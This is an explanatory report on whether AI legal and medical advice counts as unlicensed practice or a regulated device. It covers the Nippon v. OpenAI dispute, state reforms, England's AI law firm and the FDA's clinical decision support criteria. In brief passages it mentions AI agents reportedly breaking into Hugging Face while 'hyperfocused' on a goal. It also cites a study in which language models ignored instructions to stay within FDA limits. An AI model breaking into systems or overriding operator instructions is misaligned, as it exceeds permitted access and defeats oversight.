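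OpenAI's point about knowledge and skill depends on an ambiguity in the Nebraska and Washington definitions, where judgment may describe either the task or whoever does it. Under the Texas test in *Parsons*, the question would be whether the advice requires legal skill. Drafting a motion to reopen a federal judgment does, however a program produces it. If the court asks instead whether ChatGPT has legal skill, OpenAI might win no matter how good ChatGPT becomes. Even then, Nippon alleges that ChatGPT passed the bar exam with a score of 297, so OpenAI would have to persuade the judge that a program can pass a test of legal knowledge without having legal knowledge.

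Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. The two positions can be consistent. A book of legal forms helps people who can't afford a lawyer, even though it has no legal skill. But unlike ChatGPT, a book can't read a letter from someone's lawyer and tell her that the lawyer is manipulating her.

The argument that the customer did the work has failed before. The Ziinet software printed it in Reynoso's court papers, and LegalZoom made it in a brief. Kalish notes that people may represent themselves without a license but that the exception covers nobody else, so a friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. But she could have used a law book or a word processor without putting its maker at legal risk. The court will have to decide whether ChatGPT's help was more like help from a friend or from a law book.

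Nippon replied that a company is responsible for its tool under ordinary product liability law. It also argued that the way OpenAI trained ChatGPT showed an intent to interfere with the settlement, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors them. Nippon later pointed the court to OpenAI's report on how its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon says contradicts OpenAI's picture of ChatGPT as a mere predictor of words. This evidence matters mostly for the interference claim, where Nippon must prove intent, because the licensing statute, as Nippon quotes it, contains no reference to intent.

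In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, technology lawyer Eran Kahana thinks courts should ask whether OpenAI released a defective product when it could have built a safer one, rather than whether it practiced law without a license. A court could then hold the company liable without deciding whether software can practice law, although Kahana concedes that no court had yet applied product law to generative AI in this setting. His safer product would refuse to draw legal conclusions about a user's own situation. Older cases drew a similar line between general information and personal advice, so courts would still have to decide where that line falls, but under product law.

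The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on October 9, 2026, and no later ruling appears to have been reported.

### Which tests would cover a capable model?

Suppose a company offers a language model that gives accurate legal advice and drafts sound wills without employee review. If courts look at what the output does for the customer, as in *Parsons* and part of *Reynoso*, the company is practicing law. The case against it gets stronger as the model improves, because better advice fits the customer's circumstances more closely. The drawback of this test is that it is so broad. A company could break the law whenever its general chatbot advised someone on whether to sign a lease, even if the advice was correct.

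If courts look for a human who did the legal work, as Laughrey did, the same company has a good chance of escaping liability, even better than LegalZoom's, because LegalZoom employed people to check its customers' answers. This gives companies an incentive to remove the people most likely to catch a mistake. The result resembles the broad reading of *Lola*, under which tasks stop being legal work once a machine can do them. Courts can avoid this result by treating the company as the one who acts, but then looking for a human adds nothing to the test.

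A seller's claims are a poor guide to what its software can do. Ihejirika's company boasted of expertise, yet the bankruptcy court found its services had negligible value. Under this test, a company that made modest claims about an excellent model would do better than one that boasted about a bad model. Sellers can also easily change their wording. Nippon alleges in its complaint that OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025, to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and OpenAI says its users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

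In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) looks instead at whether the user could reasonably rely on the advice. She borrows the idea from *Togstad*, a 1980 Minnesota case about when a lawyer-client relationship begins, and concludes that a person who had helped Dela Torre as ChatGPT did would probably have been practicing law. Relying on a model becomes more reasonable as the model improves, so this test would cover a capable model more readily than a poor one. But *Togstad* concerned advice from an attorney, and a court would have to extend it considerably to cover a chatbot.

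The *Reynoso* court relied on both the seller's claims and the software's output, so both sides in *Nippon* can argue from the decision. OpenAI can say that it never sold ChatGPT as a bankruptcy expert or any kind of lawyer. But Kahana says OpenAI told the public in its marketing that ChatGPT could pass the bar exam.

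## How have courts and legislatures rewritten the rules on legal services?

Judges in the software cases had to fit new products into old definitions of law practice. Lawmakers and regulators can change the definitions, and they have gone in opposite directions. Texas exempts legal software that carries a warning, while a bill in New York would let customers sue the owner of a chatbot that gives professional advice. These choices reflect a dispute about whether people who can't afford a lawyer are better off with a program's advice or without it.

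### Is unreliable advice better than none?

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that advises state courts, made the access-to-justice case for changing the rules on unlicensed legal practice in *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (August 2025). NCSC cites a survey in which 66% of Americans had faced a legal problem within four years and had resolved only 49% of those problems. In debt collection, as many as 95% of cases can end in a default judgment, which a court enters when the debtor never responds. NCSC argues that strict bans on unlicensed advice make little sense for people who cannot afford a lawyer and already ask ChatGPT, and that the bans discourage companies from building better tools.

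Bednarz, Byram and colleagues (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, a toolkit for regulators, add that free work by lawyers cannot fill the gap, because each American lawyer would have to do more than 900 hours of it a year, up from about 30. They also doubt that the bans mainly serve consumers, since complaints often come from lawyers rather than unhappy customers. During the Depression, bar associations used the bans to drive out auto clubs that were handling tens of thousands of legal claims a year for their members. The historians who studied that campaign found no documented evidence that the clubs had harmed anyone.

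But a tenant who can't judge the advice she gets about an eviction may lose her home. NCSC concedes that few legal AI tools have been rigorously studied and that a "disappointing number" launched with little evidence of testing. People who represent themselves are already filing papers that cite cases an AI invented. And some people who turn to software already have other help. Dela Torre had lawyers until she consulted ChatGPT, according to Nippon's complaint.

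The figures on unmet need are not evidence that AI tools meet it. Utah ran the most relevant experiment, a "sandbox" that from 2020 let approved companies offer services that would otherwise be unauthorized practice. Consumers made very few complaints, but a draft report in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) papers warns against concluding much from this. The one approved service with little or no lawyer involvement never launched, and nobody collects comparable data on complaints about ordinary lawyers.

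Two court projects in the toolkit are more relevant to how a rule should be worded. The Los Angeles Superior Court had a tool that explained options for traffic tickets in general terms. Use more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each person's ticket. A family-law chatbot that couldn't see the facts of a case was only 60% accurate, too unreliable to release. But many definitions of law practice allow only lawyers to apply the law to one person's facts. A rule that limits software to general information pushes developers toward the less useful design.

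### A warning in Texas, a lawyer's review in North Carolina

After the *Parsons* ruling against Quicken Family Lawyer in 1999, Texas changed its definition of law practice. Section 81.101(c) of the Government Code now excludes the creation, sale or online display of software and similar products, as long as they "clearly and conspicuously" tell users that they can't take the place of an attorney's advice. Texas wrote this clause for packaged software, long before chatbots were sold, although the Utah draft report describes it as recent and as a carve-out for AI.

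Texas therefore no longer uses human judgment as the test of whether providing software counts as practicing law. The exemption does not depend on how much the program decides or whether a lawyer helped make it. A program like the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine, which chose legal exemptions for its customers, could qualify by displaying a one-sentence disclaimer, although a person who made the same choices for a customer would still need a license. The exemption is less certain to cover a chatbot, because a court could decide that writing a new answer to each question is a service and that the legislature exempted only the distribution of a product.

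Section 84-2.2 of North Carolina's General Statutes, as Bednarz and colleagues summarize it, allows interactive software to generate legal documents from a customer's answers once a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed the software. The rule still relies on human judgment, but the lawyer exercises it before any customer uses the software and doesn't have to stay involved afterwards.

A lawyer can review a decision tree like LegalZoom's in full, but can't do the same for a language model because it has no finished set of clauses. A company could avoid this problem by using the model only to ask questions and choose among clauses that a lawyer had already read.

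### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

A nonlawyer breaks Colorado's rule on unauthorized practice by owning or controlling a "website, application, software, bot, or other technology" that interactively provides "services involving the exercise of legal judgment". This makes the owner responsible, which settles one of the questions in the *Nippon* case. The rule doesn't specify who must exercise the judgment, so a company could still argue that its chatbot exercises none. A Colorado court would probably reject that argument, because accepting it would leave the reference to bots with very little to cover.

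In 2024 a subcommittee of the Colorado Supreme Court's advisory committee began work on an exemption for AI. It had trouble finding wording that protected consumers and left room for new products, so it turned to an enforcement policy instead. In September 2025 Colorado became the first state to adopt a general policy of this kind. Under it, the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which enforces the rule, "generally will refrain from prosecuting" a provider that meets certain conditions, which Bednarz and colleagues reprint in full.

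The provider must stay out of most matters that could lead to imprisonment and any that involve a child's safety or a parent's rights. A licensed lawyer must supervise the work or serve as a compliance officer who enforces quality standards. Users must acknowledge that they are not getting advice from a licensed lawyer, and the provider must disclose its privacy policies. The provider also loses protection if it claims to be as good as a lawyer, causes direct harm through gross negligence, or fails to take reasonable steps to guard against invented cases.

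The rule itself still depends on legal judgment, but the office decides whether to prosecute based on the stakes, the safeguards and any harm. The policy also brings back human involvement through a compliance officer. This lawyer doesn't have to read each answer, so the lawyer's judgment may go only into testing and monitoring the system, not into any particular customer's problem. It would be hard for general chatbots to qualify, even though many people use them, because their owners would have to turn away questions about criminal charges and child custody.

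The policy gives providers limited protection. It is a pilot lasting at most three years, it lacks the force of law, and it wouldn't stop a private lawsuit like Nippon's. Colorado enforces its ban on unauthorized practice only through civil proceedings, but in states that also treat unauthorized practice as a crime, a similar policy would need the support of criminal prosecutors.

Bednarz and colleagues nevertheless recommend that other states adapt the idea, because a regulator can issue a policy quickly and revise it as the technology changes. More than 250 people contributed to their toolkit, including bar leaders, regulators and entrepreneurs. The toolkit includes an exercise, based on one used in Colorado, that shows how hard it is to draw the line by task. Participants consider whether an AI tool should be allowed to explain a contract, point out unusual terms, help rewrite them, or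 tell the customer whether to sign. The bakery owner with the long lease might want all four. Participants must assume that the tool is acceptably accurate, so any remaining disagreement is about which work to reserve for lawyers.

### Utah's draft exemption

Utah defines the practice of law without using the word "judgment". Its rule covers representing another person through advice, drafting and similar work done by "applying the law and associated legal principles to that person's facts and circumstances". A company whose software does this cannot avoid the rule by arguing that software has no judgment.

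In 2025 a Utah Supreme Court justice proposed a committee to evaluate the sandbox and recommend reforms, according to the court's *February 5, 2026 Reg Reform Agenda and Materials* (2026). One of the committee's working groups deals with AI. By March 20, the justices had seemed interested in exempting some AI services and open to disclaimers, according to the court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026).

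At the same meeting, Ransom Wydner, formerly of the legal technology company SixFifty, suggested that clearer definitions of "drafting a document" and "applying law to facts" might help companies more than a narrow exemption. The discussion also raised a problem with disclaimers. Users of AI legal tools may seldom think they are talking to a lawyer. More often, they may not know when they need one, and a notice saying "this is not a lawyer" does little to help with that.

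In April the group chose to pursue a formal rule instead of a court order. An order would be quicker to change but would give investors less certainty. According to the Utah Supreme Court's minutes for April 17, members worried about a draft that used the term "electronic non-lawyer". Some wanted the rule to describe conduct without specifying who or what performs it. They also doubted that consumers would understand what it means to have no attorney-client relationship, and wanted the notice to explain the practical consequences.

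The August 26 draft follows the second suggestion more closely than the first. It would permit nonlawyers to provide "legal services through technology-based tools, including artificial intelligence", if they give users conspicuous notice of the tool's limits and risks. They would have to disclose that the tool is not an attorney and can make mistakes, and that anything users type is not confidential and could be used in litigation. Other legal remedies for consumer harm would remain.

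Under this wording, whether the rule allows an AI tool depends on the technology, not on whether the service involves judgment or applies law to facts. An unlicensed consultant who reads the bakery owner's lease and advises her is breaking the rule. But if he pastes the lease into a chatbot and passes on its answer with the required notices, he can argue that he provided the service "through" a technology-based tool and is therefore exempt. The drafters could prevent this by limiting the exemption to tools that consumers use themselves.

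The group met on September 2 to discuss the draft, which still contained a bracketed question about whether to require a lawyer's involvement, as Colorado does, or only a warning, as Texas does. The draft report recommends that the Utah State Bar's enforcement staff review the rule before public comment. The supreme court would then have to approve it, and there is no record so far that the court has.

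### New York's comparison with a human

Senator Gonzalez introduced New York's Senate Bill 7263 in April 2025. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, describes the version before the Senate in March 2026. It would bar anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot from letting it give "substantive" advice that, "if provided by a human", would be unauthorized practice of law or another licensed profession. A developer that only licenses the underlying technology to someone else would be exempt.

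This wording avoids the argument over whether ChatGPT has legal knowledge or skill. A court would imagine a person giving the same answer and apply existing law to that person, so the result would not depend on how good the software became. Where existing law uses human judgment as a test, the court would still apply that test, but only to the advice.

According to Dechert, users could sue for their actual losses, plus costs and attorneys' fees if the violation was willful. The proprietor would have to tell users that they were talking to an AI, but this notice would not be a defense. Although the bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, a proprietor could be liable under this test even if its chatbot never claimed to be a lawyer. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reports that the sponsors want professional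 advice to come only from licensed humans.

The bill makes no obvious allowance for careful tools. Sateesh Nori, who works on legal services in New York, presented two such tools to the Utah group in May: Roxanne, which helps tenants get repairs, and Depositron, which helps them recover security deposits. The group's minutes list both as at risk of shutdown if the bill passes. The limit to actual losses reduces that risk, because a tenant who received sound advice would have little to sue for. But a small nonprofit might still close a tool to avoid the cost of defending it.

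The bill has not become law. The Senate amended it on May 26, 2026, and sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, the last action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), adds a list of covered professions. In October, New York enacted a different chatbot bill, which protects children from unsafe chatbot features, as LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

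### Protecting the title and policing the claims

NCSC's white paper offers states three options that can be combined. States can permit vetted AI tools, test tools in a sandbox, or narrow the ban on practicing law without a license so that it covers only people who "hold themselves out as lawyers or attorneys". The last option would mainly restrict the title of lawyer rather than the work, so companies and unlicensed people could give legal advice outside the courtroom as long as they didn't pose as lawyers.

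The test would no longer involve judgment. Unlike the Texas exemption, this change would treat the consultant and the chatbot alike, so nobody would gain an advantage by replacing a person with a program. But consumers would lose the protection of licensing for advice that can be as hard to check as before.

Regulators can also act against false claims about software without addressing the definition of law practice. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised its AI service as "the world's first robot lawyer". A 2025 order required the company to stop making deceptive claims, pay $193,000 and notify customers, as Bednarz and colleagues report. The case concerned whether the product could replace a lawyer's expertise as advertised, not whether giving legal advice requires a human. This kind of enforcement works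 well against bad products that companies oversell, but it is less effective against an honest seller whose tool sometimes gives harmful advice. Claims like DoNotPay's also become harder to call deceptive as models improve.

### England licenses the firm

In England and Wales, people generally don't need a license to give legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a list of activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorized people and firms. Whether an activity is reserved depends on whether it is on the list, regardless of how much judgment it takes. An English baker could therefore get advice on her lease from a chatbot without anyone breaking the licensing law.

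Debt recovery can cross that line when a creditor goes to court. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized its first purely AI-based law firm, Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. According to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, users upload their invoices and contracts, and the system generates documents, handles correspondence and guides them through the claim.

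The SRA checked how the firm would control quality, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, where invented citations are a particular danger, and it takes a step only if the client approves. A client's approval is weak evidence that a step is legally sound, but named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Because the SRA licensed a firm with accountable people in it, it did not have to decide whether software can be a lawyer. In Garfield's first reported court victory, a human barrister argued the final hearing, according to Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory*.

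A dispute about human staff soon raised doubts about this model. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys sued Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart over unpaid fees. Peter Middleton, who worked for the solicitors handling the claim, signed the particulars of claim although he had no practising certificate (Taylor Wessing, *Who can do what in litigation*, 2026). In 2025 the High Court held that someone like Middleton could assist a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it himself, even under supervision.

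If supervision could not make an unqualified employee's work lawful, it was doubtful that it could make a program's work lawful. Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked the SRA for urgent guidance on AI. Garfield was less concerned. Its founder, Philip Young, said in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that he oversaw the documents himself. He added that 70% to 80% of letters sent before a claim led to payment or another resolution, and that under a 2023 ruling this early work does not count as conducting litigation.

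The Court of Appeal reversed the High Court on March 31, 2026, in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). It held that an unauthorized person may perform any task in the conduct of litigation on behalf of an authorized individual who keeps responsibility for it. The court said delegation requires "proper direction, management supervision and control", as quoted in The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation*, but left the details to regulators. The judges relied partly on the fact that solicitors had widely delegated work to unqualified staff before the 2007 act, and they did not think Parliament had meant to end the practice, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal overturns ruling in CILEX and others v Mazur*.

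The ruling helps AI-based firms, but only by analogy. If a solicitor may delegate a task to an unqualified clerk, there is a good argument that she may give it to a program over which she has as much control. But the court was interpreting a law about persons, and the history it relied on involved no software that could draft a claim. The ruling also has limits for human staff. Lady Justice Andrews warned that an unauthorized individual still commits an offense if they are really the one carrying on the litigation, unless they do so on an authorized person's behalf. LexisNexis (2026) notes that "conduct of litigation" still has no settled meaning.

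In England, human judgment now matters mainly as a duty of the supervising solicitor. The Law Society advises firms to keep records showing that authorized people take professional responsibility for key formal steps and strategic decisions. In June 2026 the Civil Litigation Brief reported new SRA guidance on supervision, covering delegation and professional judgment. For Garfield, the practical question is how many documents one solicitor can properly oversee. Young said he would hire more solicitors if the system produced more than he could look at.

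## When does a doctor's review keep medical software unregulated?

In England, a solicitor who delegates work to a program must supervise it. American law exempts some medical software from regulation because its makers intend a doctor or other health professional to judge the diagnoses or treatments it suggests.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long treated software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device, which may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale. In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 520(o)(1)(E) excludes certain clinical decision support software.

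### The four criteria

The exemption is one long sentence in the U.S. Code. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), divides it into four criteria, and software must meet all of them to qualify.

Software fails Criterion 1 if its maker intends it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. Software that marks possible tumors on a scan is therefore a device even if a radiologist checks every mark.

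Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. But FDA treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyzes the stream fails criterion 1.

Criterion 3 requires that the software support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. FDA counts nurses, pharmacists and other licensed practitioners as health care professionals. The agency interprets the criterion to exclude software intended to "replace or direct" the professional's judgment.

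Criterion 4 is the exemption's main test of human judgment. The maker must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to "rely primarily" on any of them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

This wording depends on what the maker intends and does not require a doctor to carry out the review. If the doctors at one hospital accept every suggestion without reading it, that alone does not make the software a device, although their habit might be evidence of what the maker actually intended. FDA advises that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for the software's suggestions in practice. But Aneesh Deoras of FDA said at a town hall for industry in March 2026, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the agency had no specific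 recommendations on how to design such tests.

Under the U.S. Code, the health secretary can return a type of exempt software to regulation after finding that its use "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for public comment before issuing a final order.

### The 2022 guidance and its critics

FDA published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Guidance does not bind companies, but they can use it to judge when to expect enforcement. The final version exempted much less software than the 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*.

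Most of the controversy concerned criterion 3. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA took the view that software does more than support a professional if it gives one specific answer or addresses a time-critical decision. Software could meet the criterion if it listed possible treatments, but not if it recommended a single treatment, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or notified the user that a patient "may exhibit signs" of one. FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The agency argued that people are more likely to accept a single answer without thinking than one from a list, and that urgency leaves them too little time to consider anything else.

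Industry replied that none of this was in the statute. The attorney Brad Thompson said the time-critical test went beyond the law and the guidance handcuffed both developers and physicians, according to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*. Senator Bill Cassidy, who later chaired the Senate's health committee, said in April 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

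The critics have a strong argument about single answers, because one recommendation is still a recommendation and the statute doesn't require a list. Their argument about urgency is weaker. A doctor with thirty seconds to act can't independently review much, so time matters under criterion 4 even though the statute doesn't mention it there. Congress also told the health secretary that, before taking the exemption away from a type of software, the secretary must consider whether professionals have "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for its recommendations. This shows Congress cared about time to review, but it also helps the critics, who can argue that FDA should have used this procedure, with its published evidence and public comment, rather than guidance.

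### What changed in January 2026

FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026). The new guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of the methods a developer might describe to users.

FDA still holds that software giving a single specific answer fails criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion", meaning that it does not plan to enforce the device rules against that software. FDA's examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic and another that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history and test results. Such software is still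 legally a device, so a later administration could start enforcing the rules again without any change to the statute.

The agency also moved time pressure and the level of automation from criterion 3 to criterion 4. This fits the statute better, and it affects enforcement because the new policy excuses only a failure of criterion 3. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains subject to enforcement, because the doctor has too little time to review the prediction. Deoras added at the town hall that 24-hour predictions don't necessarily fail criterion 4. The 2026 text drops the argument that people are more likely to accept a single answer, but it still cites the same 2004 paper on automation bias.

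The disclosure advice is looser too. In 2022 FDA advised developers to summarize the "logic or methods" behind the software's recommendations. They can now summarize the "general approach" in as much detail as suits the user, and the logic is only an example of what they might include. FDA still advises them to identify the inputs, describe the data and the validation studies, and tell the doctor about missing information. It now also advises them to put the most useful information first to avoid overloading doctors.

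Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, while Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA did not seek public comment. One pair of examples supports the view that the changes are more than minor. In 2022, FDA classed any program as a device if it used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. Under the 2026 guidance, a program is not a device if it uses the same information to tell a doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which a chemotherapy drug is approved and also meets criterion 4.

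FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions under criterion 3. In September 2026, FDA's website still listed the January version as current.

### A sepsis alarm and a differential diagnosis

Suppose a hospital program reads test results in patients' records and sounds an alarm when it detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a clinic, a doctor sees a patient who has had joint pain and fatigue for weeks, and types the patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a language model. The model returns a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, with reasons for each.

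| Criterion | Sepsis alarm, 2022 | Sepsis alarm, 2026 | Differential diagnosis, 2022 | Differential diagnosis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Passes with separate test results | Passes with separate test results | Passes, though repeated vital signs might count as a pattern | Passes; vital signs from separate visits are generally not a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Passes | Passes | Uncertain if the model's sources are unverified | Uncertain if the model's sources are unverified |
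| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails: specific output and time-critical | Fails: specific output | A list passes; a single diagnosis fails | A list passes; a single diagnosis fails, but FDA may not enforce |
| 4. Independent review | Fails: too little time | Fails: too little time | Depends on what the doctor can check | Depends on what the doctor can check |

The sepsis alarm is a device under both versions, and FDA gives a nearly identical example. If the program also analyzed hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, it would fail criteria 1 and 2 as well.

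The program might escape enforcement if it instead gave the ward team a risk score each morning for patients who were not yet seriously ill, and the team discussed the score on rounds. In 2022 the score alone would have failed criterion 3. At the town hall, FDA said it would not enforce against a single risk score where one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. The hospital would still have to show that the team had enough time to check the score, which is difficult with a disease that can worsen within hours.

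Criterion 2 is the hardest for the language model to meet. FDA expects general medical information to be verified and reliable, like a published study or a practice guideline. It says it would continue to regulate a program that drew a specific diagnosis from information nobody could trace to accepted sources. A model trained on a large, mixed collection of text may have trouble meeting that standard unless the developer makes it rely on a known set of guidelines.

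For Criterion 3, the enforcement policy in the 2026 guidance covers a differential diagnosis that narrows to one condition "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". Knowing whether the alternatives are improbable requires working out the diagnosis, which the model does here. If it wrongly dismisses a second condition, it gives one answer where two were appropriate, and the policy does not clearly cover that output. The developer can't know in advance how often this will happen without good evidence of the model's accuracy, which developers of exempt products don't have to submit to FDA.

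### What is the basis of a model's answer?

A doctor cannot review a neural network's answer by following its calculations, because the network combines the patient's data with many numbers learned in training, and those numbers are not steps in a medical argument. If "basis" meant the calculation, no large network could meet criterion 4.

FDA reads it differently. Asked about language models at the town hall, Deoras said one may meet the criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations. Some of the information called for in the guidance is about the program as a whole, such as the data behind it and its results in validation studies. This helps a doctor decide how far to trust the program in general, but a doctor who follows an answer because the program has a good record is still relying on the program.

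An example in FDA's guidance suggests that a good record is not enough for the agency either. In the example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. FDA classes it as a device partly because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the suggestions. The developer also left out details about the inputs and how it separated its training data from its validation data.

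A language model can easily give reasons for any answer. For the patient with joint pain, it might suggest lupus and cite a rash and a low platelet count. The doctor can check both facts and compare them with the published criteria for lupus. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates the diagnosis, and that process doesn't guarantee that the rash and platelet count led it to suggest lupus.

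The "basis" for a recommendation could mean either what caused the software to produce it or the evidence that supports it. Under the first reading, a model's generated explanation may misstate the basis even when every medical fact in it is true. Under the second, the explanation can qualify as long as the doctor can check it. The second reading fits the statute better, since Congress wanted the doctor to be able to decide without relying primarily on the software. She can do that by judging the evidence for a diagnosis such as lupus, regardless of how the model reached it.

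Even on this reading, the explanation can mislead the doctor by leaving something out. Suppose the patient takes a drug that lowers platelet counts, and the explanation omits it. If the doctor checks only the stated reasons, she will find them all correct and may accept the wrong diagnosis. FDA partly anticipates this problem by recommending that the inputs "do not omit material information". Her review is therefore independent only if she also checks the patient's record for evidence missing from the explanation.

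None of the three programs that FDA describes as passing criterion 4 uses an explanation written by a model. One matches a kidney patient's details to practice guidelines, and another ranks cancer drugs and shows the doctor the full clinical studies. A language model could work similarly by retrieving guidelines and quoting the relevant passages. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes a roughly similar tool, Prof Valmed, which uses ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and published literature and was certified as a medical device in Europe in 2025. An American developer with a similar design would have a fair case that its product isn't a device.

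### Can instructions keep a language model within the exemption?

A developer can design a conventional program to show only a list of options. A language model is much harder to limit in this way because it answers in free text and the user can ask it anything. The doctor with the lupus patient could use the same model an hour later for someone who is collapsing.

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular language models to stay within FDA's guidance and gave them a range of clinical scenarios. Both models still readily produced the kind of decision support that FDA regulates as a device. At the time, FDA had not authorized any language model for clinical decision support.

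The result is good evidence that instructing those models to comply was not a reliable safeguard. The answers may still have been medically correct, because a correct emergency instruction is also device-like. The experiment also predates the 2026 guidance, under which FDA might ignore some single recommendations it would have regulated before. Newer models may follow such instructions better, although a doctor in an emergency would probably want the specific answer that the instructions forbid.

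The legal consequences are less clear, because whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reports that language models can fall outside device regulation if their makers did not design them for medical purposes, and that people already use such unregulated models in medicine. A company that sells a general chatbot can argue that it never intended the chatbot to diagnose anyone. That argument resembles the Texas exemption for legal software with a disclaimer, since both depend more on how the seller presents the product than on what it can do. The argument is much weaker for a company that markets its model to hospitals as a diagnostic aid.

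### When the software is better than the doctor

Language models already outperform some older diagnostic software. *Large language models rewrite the diagnostic rheumatology playbook* (Benavent, Roig-Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a comparison by Kremer and colleagues on 60 written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. Four general-purpose models named the exact diagnosis in 35% of cases, against 8.9% for three established diagnostic programs. The median time to a result was about 20 seconds for the models and more than three minutes for the older programs. The study compared programs with each other, so it doesn't show that the models were better than rheumatologists, but the exemption has to work for models that are.

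A doctor who reviews medical software's answers can correct its mistakes, but she can also overrule correct answers. Suppose a program is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients. The doctor fixes 40 of those errors and overrules 20 correct answers, so her review improves the result for 20 patients overall. A better version is wrong for only 20 of the 1,000. If she catches errors and overrules correct answers at the same rates as before, she fixes 8 errors and introduces about 22, so her review now makes the results worse overall.

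She could avoid this by overruling the program less often. But then she would be relying primarily on it, and the exemption is meant for software whose maker doesn't intend that.

These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out that real doctors may know things nobody entered into the computer, such as that a patient has stopped taking her pills. FDA expects professionals to combine the software's recommendations with other information they have. Such review can stay useful even when the program reasons better than the doctor, though it becomes less useful as programs gain access to more of what doctors know.

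Criterion 4 discourages a company from telling doctors to simply follow its program, even if it can prove that patients do best that way. Telling them so would show that the company intends them to rely primarily on the program, and the program would become a device. Software is not exempt merely because it performs better. But the company can stay exempt by continuing to describe the program as support for the doctor's own judgment, even after doctors have mostly stopped doing the review that justified the exemption.

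The doctor's review takes the place of the FDA's. An exempt company doesn't have to show the agency that its program is accurate, so doctors might stop checking a program that was never accurate enough to use unchecked. The health secretary can withdraw the exemption, but someone would first have to collect evidence that the program is likely to cause serious harm.

Regulation doesn't guarantee good evidence either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. Of these devices, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies were randomized trials. Ending the exemption would therefore improve safety only if the FDA also required better studies than it often has.

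### Software that advises patients

The exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals. FDA states that software meets the definition of a device if it supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers. In one of FDA's examples, a program that helps people with diabetes calculate their insulin dose fails criterion 3 because it is not for a professional, and criterion 4 because the decision is time-critical.

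The patient with joint pain could enter the same symptoms and test results into the clinic's diagnostic software at home and get the same list of conditions. But a company that offered the software to patients for this purpose could not use the exemption. Congress relied on a professional to catch the software's mistakes, and a patient at home usually has no one to do that. Texas, by contrast, lets companies sell legal software directly to the public if they display a warning.

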